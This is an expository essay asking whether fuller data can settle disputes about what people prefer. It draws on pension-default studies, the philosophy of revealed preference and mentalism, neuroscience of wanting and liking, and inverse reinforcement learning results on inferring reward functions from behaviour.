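# Whether fuller data can settle disputes about what human preferences are

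## What would it take to settle a dispute about preferences?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee, or a bigger pension later above higher pay now. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Pollsters and psychologists try to measure them, and developers of AI systems rely on them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that most work on AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, assumes that preferences represent those values adequately. They argue against that assumption.

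When people in any of these fields disagree about what somebody prefers, the natural response is to collect more data. Sometimes this ends the disagreement, but sometimes both sides accept every new figure and still disagree. The outcome depends on what the dispute is about and what sort of data is collected. A single case is enough to show the difference between these possibilities.

### The employees who never enrolled

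Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement plan into which employees pay part of their wages and to which the employer often contributes. Under an opt-in rule, a new employee who does nothing is not enrolled. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, studied three large companies where only 26 to 43 percent of employees had joined such a plan six months after starting work. The companies then switched to automatic enrolment, under which an employee who does nothing is enrolled. After the switch, 86 to 96 percent of new hires were participating at six months. Under both rules, employees were free to choose either option.

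Staying out of the plan under the opt-in rule may not show that a person didn't want to save. The same economists surveyed employees at another company and checked the answers against the plan's records. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little, 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of those 24 did so. Those who said they saved too little were in fact saving less, contributing 5.8 percent of their income to the plan, against 9.0 percent among those who thought their rate was about right. The survey covered only one firm, with 195 usable responses, and most respondents were already contributing, so it is only indirect evidence about people who never enrolled. Choi and colleagues also warn that it is unclear what people mean when they say they save too little.

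The case already contains two ways of finding out what a person prefers, and they give opposite results. An observer can infer a revealed preference from what the person chooses, here from enrolment records, or a stated preference from what the person says in a survey, rating or interview.

Economists usually represent a ranking with numbers, which they call utility. If someone prefers enrolling to not enrolling, any two numbers will do as long as enrolling gets the higher one, such as 2 and 1 or 200 and 1. These numbers convey only the ranking. Stronger theorems show that the size of the gaps between the numbers can also be meaningful if the person's rankings of risky prospects obey certain axioms of rationality.

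A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as its wording, the order of the options or the default, that is thought to be irrelevant to the value of the options. Whether it is irrelevant depends on what the person choosing cares about. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream on one occasion and ice cream over hot chocolate on another. If the first occasion was in winter and the second in summer, her choices are consistent, because the season changes how much each option is worth to her. Calling the pension default a frame therefore assumes that employees do not value a pension more, or less, for having received it automatically.

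### Four disagreements in one

People who argue about employees who never enrolled may disagree about whether most of them would join under a different rule and end up with more money. Records of enrolment, contributions and withdrawals bear directly on this. Such disputes can run for years, but they respond to evidence. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates from first-year contributions, as early studies did, that automatic savings policies raise saving by 2.6 percent of income. The estimate falls to 0.6 percent once the paper accounts for job changes, forfeited employer contributions, withdrawals and the tendency of employees outside these policies to catch up. The sample is only nine firms, and a larger one might change the estimate again, but economists can calculate it without first settling what a preference is.

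Two people who accept every enrolment figure may still disagree about which hypothesis about preferences explains the choices. The non-joiners might rather spend the money now, or they might want to save but keep putting off the paperwork. They might take the default as advice, which *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) suggests is part of the explanation, alongside inertia. Or joining early might not be worth the effort. Choi and colleagues summarise a 2024 model by the economist Choukhmane in which a switching cost of $250, frequent job changes and employer contributions that employees can keep only after a couple of years are together enough to produce the observed pattern. In that model, workers join later because joining has become more worthwhile. A procrastinator who eventually fills in the form would also join later, so the fact that opt-in employees catch up over time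 doesn't by itself favour either account.

Evidence bears on a dispute of this sort when the rival hypotheses predict different results. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a firm that gave new employees 30 days to decide whether to join its savings plan. Under such a deadline, people who were merely putting off the form should join, while people who would rather spend the money should not. Enrolment fell between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. This seems to support procrastination as the explanation, but a deadline also stops the default from serving as advice and makes some of the effort unavoidable, so it doesn't isolate one cause. Another test would be to examine firms where the employer's contributions belong to the employee from the first day, since Choukhmane's account predicts earlier enrolment there.

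Now suppose the two sides also agree about the explanation. Both believe that every month for thirty years, a certain employee meant to fill in the form and never did. Someone who thinks a preference is only a pattern of choice will say she did not prefer to save, while someone who thinks it is a mental state, which a person may fail to act on out of inertia, will say she did. They agree about everything she did and thought but disagree about what a preference is.

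It is less clear what evidence would bear on this, but some might. Scientists can justify using a concept if it helps explain things, and a theory that includes hidden preferences might predict behaviour that a theory without them misses. But part of the argument is about which definition is useful. Goldin and Reck define preference by how far an option furthers a person's objectives, and they reject defining it by observed choice because that would "assume away the possibility of framing effects". That is a good reason to adopt their definition if one wants to study framing effects. A committed behaviourist could reply that these effects are changes in preference that occur when the default changes.

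The remaining disagreement is about which preferences should count, for instance when an employer picks a default or a government judges whether people are better off. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and use a small calculation to show how the two can differ. In their example, an effort lowers a person's utility by 4 units when she makes it and raises it by 6 units one period later. She gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything in the future. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the effort is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, and she plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss is in the present and counts in full, so the effort is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she doesn't make it. The same reversal will happen with every such plan.

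An economist who knew these weights exactly could predict everything she will do without knowing whether to side with the plan or with the later refusal. Beshears and colleagues therefore split the task into a model of behaviour, whose parameters the researcher estimates from data, and a set of normative axioms that determine which of those parameters deserve respect. One such axiom might be that later welfare counts for as much as present welfare, apart from the risk of dying first. They offer this as one method among six. Other methods use people's own statements about their goals (70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit), the choices of experienced people, and the choices of well-informed people. These are all evidence of a kind, but someone has to decide that experience or reflection confers authority, and that decision can matter a great deal. The Stern report on climate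 change, published in 2006, discounted the welfare of future generations at 0.1 percent a year on ethical grounds, whereas household saving implies a rate of around 5 percent. A more precise estimate of the household rate would not show that Stern was wrong to set it aside.

### Estimation and identification

Statisticians distinguish two ways that data can fall short. Estimation is the problem of getting close to a quantity from a limited sample, while identification is the problem of whether even an unlimited sample would determine it.

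Suppose a town wants to know what share of residents support a new levy, and opinion is split near 50 percent. With a random sample of n people, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). That is roughly 10 percentage points either way for 100 respondents, 1 point for 10,000, and a tenth of a point for a million. If one person expects 48 percent support and another expects 52, the town can settle their dispute by paying for a bigger poll.

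Now suppose the question has two reasonable wordings, and 40 percent say yes to one while 60 percent say yes to the other. A bigger poll makes both figures more exact but doesn't close the 20-point gap. The town then knows precisely how its residents respond to each wording, but still doesn't know how many of them support the levy. Goldin and Reck set up the same problem with an invented case in which 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65 percent do when they must opt out. They treat both shares as known, leave sampling error to an appendix, and find that the shares still don't settle what the customers prefer.

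How open the question is depends on what one is willing to assume. If we assume that people who answer the same way under both wordings mean what they say, and that the wording sways people in only one direction, then 40 percent of the town supports the levy under either wording, 40 percent opposes it under either, and 20 percent goes with the wording. True support must then lie between 40 and 60 percent, depending on what that last group wants. Without the assumption about direction, it is possible that everyone's answer depends on the wording, with 40 percent saying yes only to the first and the other 60 percent saying yes only to the second. In that case, we can learn nothing from the poll about anyone's support, and the true figure could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Averaging the results from the two wordings to get 50 percent assumes that the swayed residents split evenly.

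A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, given the stated assumptions. A question is underdetermined if two or more incompatible answers fit all the data that could be gathered. Whether a quantity is identifiable can therefore depend on the assumptions as well as the data. In the example, the assumption about direction narrows the range from 100 points to 20, which no number of extra respondents could have done.

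### Three ways for data to be fuller

People who say that better data would resolve a dispute about preferences may mean more data of the same kind, such as more respondents to the same poll or the same enrolment records from more firms. Such data fixes estimation problems. Disputes about how many people would choose each option often require it, but it doesn't help with the 20-point gap.

They may instead mean better-designed data. The town could assign the two wordings at random, which would at least ensure that the gap comes from the wording and not from a difference between the people who got each version. Choi and colleagues had no random assignment in their pension study, but they came close by comparing 62,430 people hired in the year after their firms introduced an automatic policy with 55,937 hired at the same firms in the year before. The 30-day deadline is another example of design,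 since it creates a situation in which explanations that usually predict the same behaviour predict different behaviour. The town might also put both wordings to the same residents and see who switches, although hearing one version can affect the answer to the other. Even a clean result would only identify the residents whom the wording sways, without showing which of their two answers to believe.

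The last possibility is a new kind of data, about beliefs, reasons or brain activity. Beshears and colleagues point out that a low saving rate is as consistent with a person who cares little about the future and correctly foresees the medical bills of old age as with one who cares a lot about the future and underestimates the bills. It would be hard to tell these two people apart from a longer run of savings records, but asking what medical costs they expect might do it quickly. Asking people why they never enrolled could similarly help with a dispute about explanation, to the extent that people know their own reasons.

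AI safety researchers have considered an extreme version of the fuller record. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online post, discusses a proposal to learn from human behaviour a utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI system could maximise it. For the sake of argument, the post assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. Commenters raised two difficulties. The first was that a person with different life experiences may end up with different values, in which case the preferences observed in the simulations would not all be the same person's. (A possible reply is to start every simulation from the person as they are today, though their values might still develop in several directions from there.) The second was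 that many different goals are consistent with the same actions, and brain data helps only if one knows how to interpret it. To find the never-enrolled employee's wish to save in a brain scan, a researcher needs some prior view of what a wish is and which processes in her brain would qualify.

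## Is a preference a pattern of choice, a mental state or something else?

A woman has smoked a pack a day for twenty years. She tells her doctor and her husband that she wants to quit, and she seems to mean it, but each morning she buys another pack. Whether she prefers smoking to quitting depends partly on facts that nobody has collected yet, such as what she would do if cigarettes cost twice as much. It also depends on what a preference is, and people who disagree about that will want different facts about her.

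### Nothing but choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain what consumers buy without referring to anything in their heads. Economists of the time relied on utility, which many of them thought nobody could measure. Samuelson aimed at "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala, *Preferences*) and replaced utility with a rule about choices. If the smoker buys cigarettes on a day when she could have afforded nicotine gum, then whenever she buys the gum instead, the cigarettes must be beyond her budget. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), Samuelson derived some of the standard results about demand from this rule, and Hendrik Houthakker obtained the rest in 1950 by adding further restrictions on choice. Some historians doubt that Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist, but other scholars took up the idea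 that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in what someone chooses.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of behaviourism in a 2008 essay, "The case for mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against choices, that a theory means no more than what it implies about choices, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. The claim about meaning matters most in the case of a smoker. Suppose one economist thinks she enjoys smoking more than she fears illness, while another thinks a craving overrides her judgement. If both predict the same purchases at every price and in every shop, Gul and Pesendorfer's view implies that they hold the same theory in different words.

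A behaviourist would say that a smoker prefers smoking, since she buys cigarettes when she could keep her money. But if she also pays for a place at a clinic, or gives her husband her bank card so that she can't buy a pack on the way to work, her choices no longer seem to fit a simple ranking. The behaviourist would count these choices as evidence of her preferences, but not what she tells her doctor, however sincere she is.

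The view that preferences are patterns of choice is attractive because economists mostly have records of choices. If preferences are something else, economists must infer them from those records and might get them wrong. But a shortage of other evidence is a weak reason to think there is nothing else to find. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists use broken pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. Economists could likewise use only choices as evidence and still think they are evidence of something else, as the term "revealed preference" suggests.

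### The trouble with beliefs

Guala illustrates the standard objection with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent believes that both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so the choice can't be the preference. An observer who also knew what each man believed could work out what he preferred, and one who knew what he preferred could often work out what he believed, but an observer who knows only their choices can't work out either. The smoker's purchases are ambiguous in the same way. If she is convinced that she can't quit, buying a pack doesn't show that she would rather smoke than quit.

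Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) concedes part of this. She argues that behaviourists must describe a person's options as that person sees them, but can keep a behavioural account of the preference itself. Tony, for example, thought only one restaurant was open, so he wasn't choosing between two. According to Beck, Thoma proposes that the description should include a feature the person believes an option has if they would choose differently when they believed it was absent. The smoker believes that her brand comes in a blue box and that it causes cancer. If believing the cigarettes were harmless would change her choice but believing the box was red would not, the description should mention cancer but not the colour.

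Beck objects that the features which make a difference are the ones the buyer cares about, so Thoma's descriptions implicitly contain information about motives. This objection seems too quick, because an economist could discover which features matter by varying what people believe about the product and recording what they buy, without any view about why those features matter. But the economist still has to refer to beliefs, and Guala thinks that admitting them betrays the original goal of getting rid of psychological concepts. That is a serious loss for someone who wanted to avoid hidden states altogether, but a much smaller one for Thoma, who mainly wants economists to be able to stay neutral about motives.

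Beck also discusses preferences among outcomes that people never get to choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players decides whether to cooperate or defect, and each would most like to defect while the other cooperates. Economists explain why both defect by citing how the players rank the four possible outcomes. But neither player ever picks an outcome, because it also depends on what the other does. The smoker might similarly prefer a world in which no shop sold cigarettes, though she cannot choose one. A behaviourist can reply that she would choose such a world if given the option. This is plausible, but her preference then consists in what she would do rather than in anything she has done.

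### Preferences as hidden causes

Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing preferences with the unobserved objects of physics. Physicists do not see electrons directly, only the vapour that condenses along their paths in a cloud chamber, but they believe in electrons because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of economic decision-making likewise require rankings that play the role of preferences. If economics is a normal science, they conclude, economists should treat preferences as real, at least provisionally, unless there are independent reasons to doubt those theories. They add that the rankings count as mental because their role is to motivate action. For this step they need only the claim that playing such a role is a good sign of being a mental state, which is weaker than the functionalist view that playing the right role is all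 it takes to be one.

The comparison is weakest where it assumes that we have no independent reasons to doubt the theories. Economists know of many situations, including the pension defaults, in which people don't behave as if they had one stable ranking. Dietrich and List reply that a model can simplify a real thing, as a physicist's model of a planet does. That is true, but it leaves open which parts of the model correspond to something in the person. They accept, for instance, that nothing in a person need correspond to one option having twice the utility of another. The smoker's single ranking might also be an artefact of the model, because the smoker may have a craving and a resolution that never combine into an overall judgement.

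Dietrich and List's argument against restricting the evidence to choices is stronger. They borrow a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small. When only the medium and the small remain, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone is consistent with both choices. Perhaps he ranks apples together with the company in which he eats them, or perhaps he always prefers bigger apples but follows a rule of politeness. Both accounts fit his choices, but they suggest different answers if someone asks for his reasons, and they may lead to different predictions about unobserved situations. So a mentalist will accept many kinds of evidence about the smoker, including purchases, interviews and physiological measurements. If none of it separates the rival accounts,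 Dietrich and List recommend the theory that posits neither too much nor too little. That is sensible advice about which theory to adopt, but it seems unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that there is any fact about which theory is correct.

Mentalists don't all agree about the smoker. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it ranks one option against another, from the person's own point of view, in light of everything the person finds relevant. Beck notes that this leaves no room for choosing against one's preferences, at least when one's beliefs are true. If the smoker knows she could walk past the shop and goes in anyway, her overall ranking put buying first, and her wish to quit was one of several considerations behind it. Hausman therefore agrees with the behaviourist that she prefers to buy, though they disagree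 about what a preference is. Someone who thinks a craving can defeat a preference would disagree with both of them about the smoker, but would agree with Hausman that preferences are in the mind.

### Coffee before a meeting

Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, opposes the common view that economists' models ascribe mental states to people. Her main example, as Beck sets it out, is a woman who drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options in fine detail, as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". But the woman probably has no attitude to "coffee on a relaxed day", because on Monday she doesn't think about meetings at all. If preferences had to be attitudes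 that people form before they choose, the theory would apply only to the rare cases in which someone deliberates in this much detail.

Beck argues that the whole mechanism that leads someone to choose coffee one day and tea another could count as a preference, even if it isn't a conscious attitude or an everyday desire and much of it lies outside her awareness. Thoma anticipates this view and doubts that it explains anything, since we would be saying that she chose coffee because of whatever made her choose coffee. Beck grants that this would explain little about a single choice but thinks it explains more about many. Suppose an economist observes her only on days without meetings and concludes that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion accurately summarizes the observed choices but is false as a claim about the mechanism, because a meeting would have changed her choice.

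This works against a behaviourist who counts only actual choices. A behaviourist who also counts what the woman would choose can reject the economist's conclusion too, because she would choose tea before a meeting. The two sides are then quite close, since both think that the right ranking must cover situations that never arise and that something about her makes it correct. Hausman replies that a readiness to choose something if one believed it available already amounts to a mental preference.

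### Dispositions in people, crabs and committees

Guala thinks both camps have misdescribed what economists do. On his view, a preference is a disposition, like fragility. To call a vase fragile is to say that it has properties that will make it break if dropped, without saying what those properties are. To say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza is to say that he will avoid it, given certain beliefs and circumstances. Guala imagines that Tony once felt sick after eating it. The next time someone offers it, he refuses because of a gut reaction. The time after that, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and eventually he refuses out of habit. Three different processes produce the refusals, but it is useful and correct to attribute a single preference to him throughout.

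So far a functionalist could agree. Guala's disagreement with mentalism comes from the range of things to which scientists attribute preferences. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Committees have preferences too, and these can take odd forms for reasons that have little to do with psychology. In one of his examples, three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates Smith, Jones and Brown as follows:

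| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| B | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| C | Jones | Brown | Smith |

A committee votes on two candidates at a time. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one, so the committee's preferences are circular. A car buyer can end up with the same pattern by using a mental shortcut, such as always picking the car that wins on two out of three features. Advice about better ways to compare cars might help the buyer, but the committee needs a different voting rule. Guala concludes that "preference" is an abstract term like "force" in physics, and that different sciences must explain what lies behind it in different cases. Hausman has accepted that his own account covers only human preferences.

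On this view, scientists can test whether an animal has preferences by varying costs and benefits and seeing whether its behaviour changes systematically. Guala says that a drug habit would fall outside the theory of choice if the user took the same amount whatever it cost, though he adds that even addicts are rarely so unresponsive. An economist could test the smoker by raising the price of her brand. If she then buys less, she is disposed to trade cigarettes off against money, and in that sense she prefers a pack to the $8 it costs. But she may also be disposed to sign up whenever someone offers her a free place at a clinic. Guala's account can accommodate both dispositions and would leave psychologists to explain why she has them, but it doesn't determine which one reflects what she really wants.

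### Could an experiment show that preferences cause choices?

Economists often say that someone chose a thing because she preferred it. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, this seems to mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, considers this objection and a related one, that a science should give causal explanations where it can. Vredenburgh answers that an explanation can instead work by unification, which roughly means bringing many separate facts under one compact description. On this view, a single ranking that fits the smoker's purchases at forty different prices would explain them even though it doesn't name a cause. Recording her purchases at another forty prices wouldn't settle whether such a ranking explains anything, because that depends on what counts as an explanation.

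Another defence, which Beck discusses at length, is that preferences can be causes even if they are only choices. It uses a popular account of causation on which one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it changes the supposed cause and cuts it off from whatever normally controls it.

Beck tests the idea on a pair of related choices. According to a standard axiom, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss that gives a coffee on heads to one that gives a tea on heads, if both give nothing on tails. Suppose an experimenter changes only the first choice, say by guiding the person's hand to the tea. Nothing inside the person has changed, so they will presumably still pick the toss that gives coffee. To change both choices, the experimenter would have to alter whatever in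 the person produces both. This suggests that the choices have a common cause and that neither causes the other.

Researchers could do something similar with the smoker. They could arrange for her shop to be shut on Monday, see whether she buys her usual pack on Tuesday, and compare this with the effect of a drug that reduces craving. If the closed shop makes no difference to Tuesday's purchase but the drug reduces her purchases on every day and in every shop, her choices probably share an inner cause. A day without cigarettes may itself affect her craving, so closing the shop wouldn't perfectly isolate the effect of a missed purchase, but repeated trials with different drugs and obstacles could make the evidence for a shared cause fairly convincing.

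A behaviourist can accept that a craving causes a smoker to buy cigarettes, and even help to measure it, while keeping the word "preference" for the purchases. An experiment that identified the craving would refute only someone who thought there was nothing behind her choices, and it's doubtful that any behaviourist thinks so. It would show what causes her behaviour, but not whether that cause should be called a preference.

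### What if we knew every physical fact about her?

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis considered the limiting case of complete physical data. He imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his movements and the workings of his brain, but have been told nothing about his mind. He then asked what determines Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis was asking how the physical facts settle the mental ones, not how to investigate Karl, since we already have those data.

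Lewis's answer relied on general principles built into our ordinary idea of a person. Under the principle of charity, Karl should mostly believe and want what we would in his place, given his upbringing and the evidence he has had. Under the principle of rationalisation, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. A further principle connects his beliefs with what he is disposed to say. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, Lewis described decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". On this view, which philosophers call interpretationism, to have a desire is for the best overall interpretation of you to include it.

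The principles can conflict. If we interpret the smoker as wanting cigarettes above all, her purchases make sense, but we have to treat what she tells her husband as insincere or mistaken. If we interpret her as wanting above all to quit, her words make sense and she wants what most of us would want in her position, but every purchase is a lapse. More facts could favour one interpretation. She might write in a private diary that she has no intention of stopping, or she might quit easily once a drug removes the craving. Unlike a behaviourist, Lewis can use all of this, because everything she does, says and undergoes is part of the physical record.

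Lewis distinguished two ways in which even the whole record could fail to decide between two interpretations. In the first, no interpretation satisfies all the principles well, and several come about equally close by making different compromises. He allowed that there may then be no fact about which of them is right. In the second, two substantially different interpretations both satisfy every principle perfectly. He refused to accept that this could happen, and said that if someone proved it could, that would only show that we had not yet found all the principles.

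Lewis presented this as a declaration of faith, and it can be challenged. Our idea of a person developed to help us deal with one another, and it may not contain enough principles to settle every case. Theorems about inferring wants from behaviour construct rival interpretations systematically, though typically with fewer constraints than Lewis used. The smoker is more likely to be a case of imperfect fit anyway. If so, Lewis's own view allows that what she wants most is indeterminate. Someone who insists on an answer would have to decide how much weight to give sincerity relative to rational action, and the physical record doesn't contain that weighting.

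### Wanting and liking in the brain

Brain research can separate processes that look the same from outside. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating what he calls "liking", the pleasure that a reward produces, from what he calls "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on behaviour. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces and mouths. A rat licks its lips at something sweet and gapes at something bitter, much as human babies do.

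In an experiment published in 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein studied rats that ate when an electrode stimulated a brain region called the lateral hypothalamus. To test whether the current made food taste better, they put sweet and bitter solutions into the rats' mouths with the current on and off, and recorded the rats' reactions. Stimulation did not increase the signs of pleasure, and if anything the rats showed more signs of distaste, so the current was making them eat without making them enjoy the food more.

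Findings like this can settle some questions about the smoker. Berridge and others have argued that human addiction resembles the rats' behaviour, though the rat experiment can't establish this by itself. If they are right, she may have a strong urge to smoke while getting little pleasure from it, and it would be wrong to explain her purchases by saying that she must enjoy smoking. An economist with only her receipts might never find out how little she enjoys it.

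But researchers would still have to decide which state to call her preference, as they would with the employee who never enrolled. They would pick the wanting if they think preferences are what drives choice, and the liking if they think people ultimately prefer what gives them pleasure. Her considered wish to quit may be a third state, because Berridge distinguishes the pull of a reward from ordinary desire, which involves a goal and some idea of how to reach it. Hausman would presumably say that all three feed into her overall ranking. Dietrich and List reject the behaviourists' refusal to look beyond choices, but they also warn against replacing explanations based on mental states with ones based on brain processes.

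### A dispute about facts or about a word?

One way to test whether the dispute is only about the word "preference" is to stop using the word and see what people still disagree about. Some disagreements remain. Guala describes behavioural economics as a scientific gamble that studying the psychology of decisions will substantially improve economists' predictions. Whether the gamble succeeds is an empirical question, as is whether the smoker's purchases and promises come from one evaluation or from two systems that barely interact.

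Other parts of the disagreement seem to disappear. Beck points out that a behaviourist about economics can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she thinks more highly of red wine. She uses the word differently at work. If she and Hausman agree about everything the smoker does, says and feels, and about what causes what, it is hard to name a further fact that one of them has got wrong. Dietrich and List report an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha that even a single theory may need both readings. He favours a mentalist reading when decision theory is used to explain choices and a behaviourist reading when it is used to prescribe them.

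The usual reply is that the choice of word matters because economists and governments commonly judge policies by whether they satisfy people's preferences. Suppose the smoker buys 30 packs a month at $8 each, and a new tax raises the price to $10. She cuts down to 24 packs and pays an extra $2 on each, or $48 in total. She also gives up six packs that, to judge by her purchases, were worth between $8 and $10 each to her, or on average about $1 more than the old price. If the government sends her a cheque for $48, she is still about $6 worse off judged by her choices, but better off judged by what she tells her doctor, because she is six packs closer to what she says she wants.

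Better data would make the figures on both sides more precise. It might show that she would have cut down by ten packs, or that she resents the tax despite her wish to quit. But the two assessments have opposite signs because they measure her benefit against different things. The choice of what to call her "preference" leads to this conflict only if we also assume that satisfying someone's preferences benefits that person. A behaviourist can drop that assumption. An economist who calls the purchases her preference, but thinks she benefits from fulfilling her wish to quit, will support the same tax as one who calls the wish her preference.

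## Do all of a person's choices together fix what the person wants?

A man eats a slice of chocolate cake every evening. Suppose the mentalists are right that what he wants is something in him that helps explain this habit. If we also knew what he would do in every situation he could face, could we work out what he wants?

Computer scientists have given this question a precise form because they want machines to learn people's goals by watching them. They represent what an agent wants as a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng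 and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals. Learning a reward function has advantages over copying what people do, because it is often a much shorter description of a task and can guide the machine in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. Many researchers assume noisy rationality, meaning that a person usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If cake is worth 1 unit more to the man than fruit, he will choose cake on e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, of evenings. If it is worth 3 units more, he will choose it on 95 percent. An observer who sees him choose cake on 95 percent of evenings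 can work backwards to infer a gap of 3. But if he eats the cake because it is at the front of the fridge, that gap partly reflects where the cake is kept, not just how much he prefers it.

### Units, and too few situations

Some ambiguity in the result is harmless. As with utility, doubling every reward leaves the man's ranking of the options unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat both this and adding a constant to every reward as unproblematic. But adding a constant can change which behaviour is best when a task can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes towards a goal, and so hurries. If every step's reward rises by 2, each step earns a point, and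 the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

Behaviour can also leave rewards open because we have seen the person in too few environments. Suppose the man can order a cake today and, when it arrives tomorrow, either eat it or leave it. Not ordering is worth 0. Here are two possible reward functions:

| | Order today | Eat tomorrow | Leave tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −4 | −10 |

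Under both explanations, ordering the cake and eating it adds up to 6, while ordering it and leaving it adds up to 0. Once the cake is in the house, eating it therefore beats leaving it by 6. So however long we watch him at this shop, we can't tell whether he enjoys cake or gets a thrill from ordering and then finds the cake a burden.

Researchers call the difference between A and B potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem, which assumes a noisily rational agent, a known environment and a known weight β on the next period. Under these assumptions, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by Φ(s) − β × E[Φ(s′)]. Φ assigns some number to each situation s, and E[Φ(s′)] is its average over the situations an action may lead to. In the example, β is 1 and Φ is −10 when there is cake in the house and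 0 otherwise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous situations and actions, again for a fixed environment. It adds that behaviour does not constrain the rewards for situations the person never reaches.

Researchers can tell A from B by watching the man in a different environment. In a town where the shop takes orders but never delivers, he gains nothing by ordering if A is correct, but gains 10 every time if B is correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that if the environments differ enough (their transition matrices are linearly independent), what a machine learns will transfer to new environments even when it can't identify the reward function completely. Researchers can also narrow the possible reward functions by making assumptions. If they assume the man cares only about which situation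 he is in, and not about what he does there, then by the lecture note's theorem his choices determine his rewards up to a constant in some environments.

Other people make the question harder to answer because they are part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds somewhat imperfectly to another player's strategy. A single pair of strategies may give too few equations to solve for the responding player's rewards. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that would make the player respond roughly the same way, which is less than knowing what the player wants. If a couple always divide the chores the same way, we may not learn how either of them would react to a different division.

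### Any want fits any behaviour

All of these results assume that we know how the person gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person with three objects:

- A policy, π, states what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
- A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the person's skill, habits, biases and weaknesses.

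A planner p and a reward function R together explain a person's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so the observer has nothing left to learn by watching.

They then prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function.

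The proof is trivial, as they say, but it covers a great deal. Even if a man's reward function ranks cake as the worst thing in the world, there is a planner, a kind of compulsion, that makes him eat cake every evening. If he stops when we double the price, a planner that makes him stop at that price fits his behavior. We could learn something by moving him to the town with the dishonest shop because we held the planner fixed. Unless we do that, watching him in new situations can't test what he wants. Asking him doesn't help either, since what he would say when asked is part of his policy, and a suitable planner will make him say it whatever he wants.

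For a single choice between cake and fruit, some of the explanations look like this:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Weak-willed: eats cake unless fruit is better by more than 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Eats cake |

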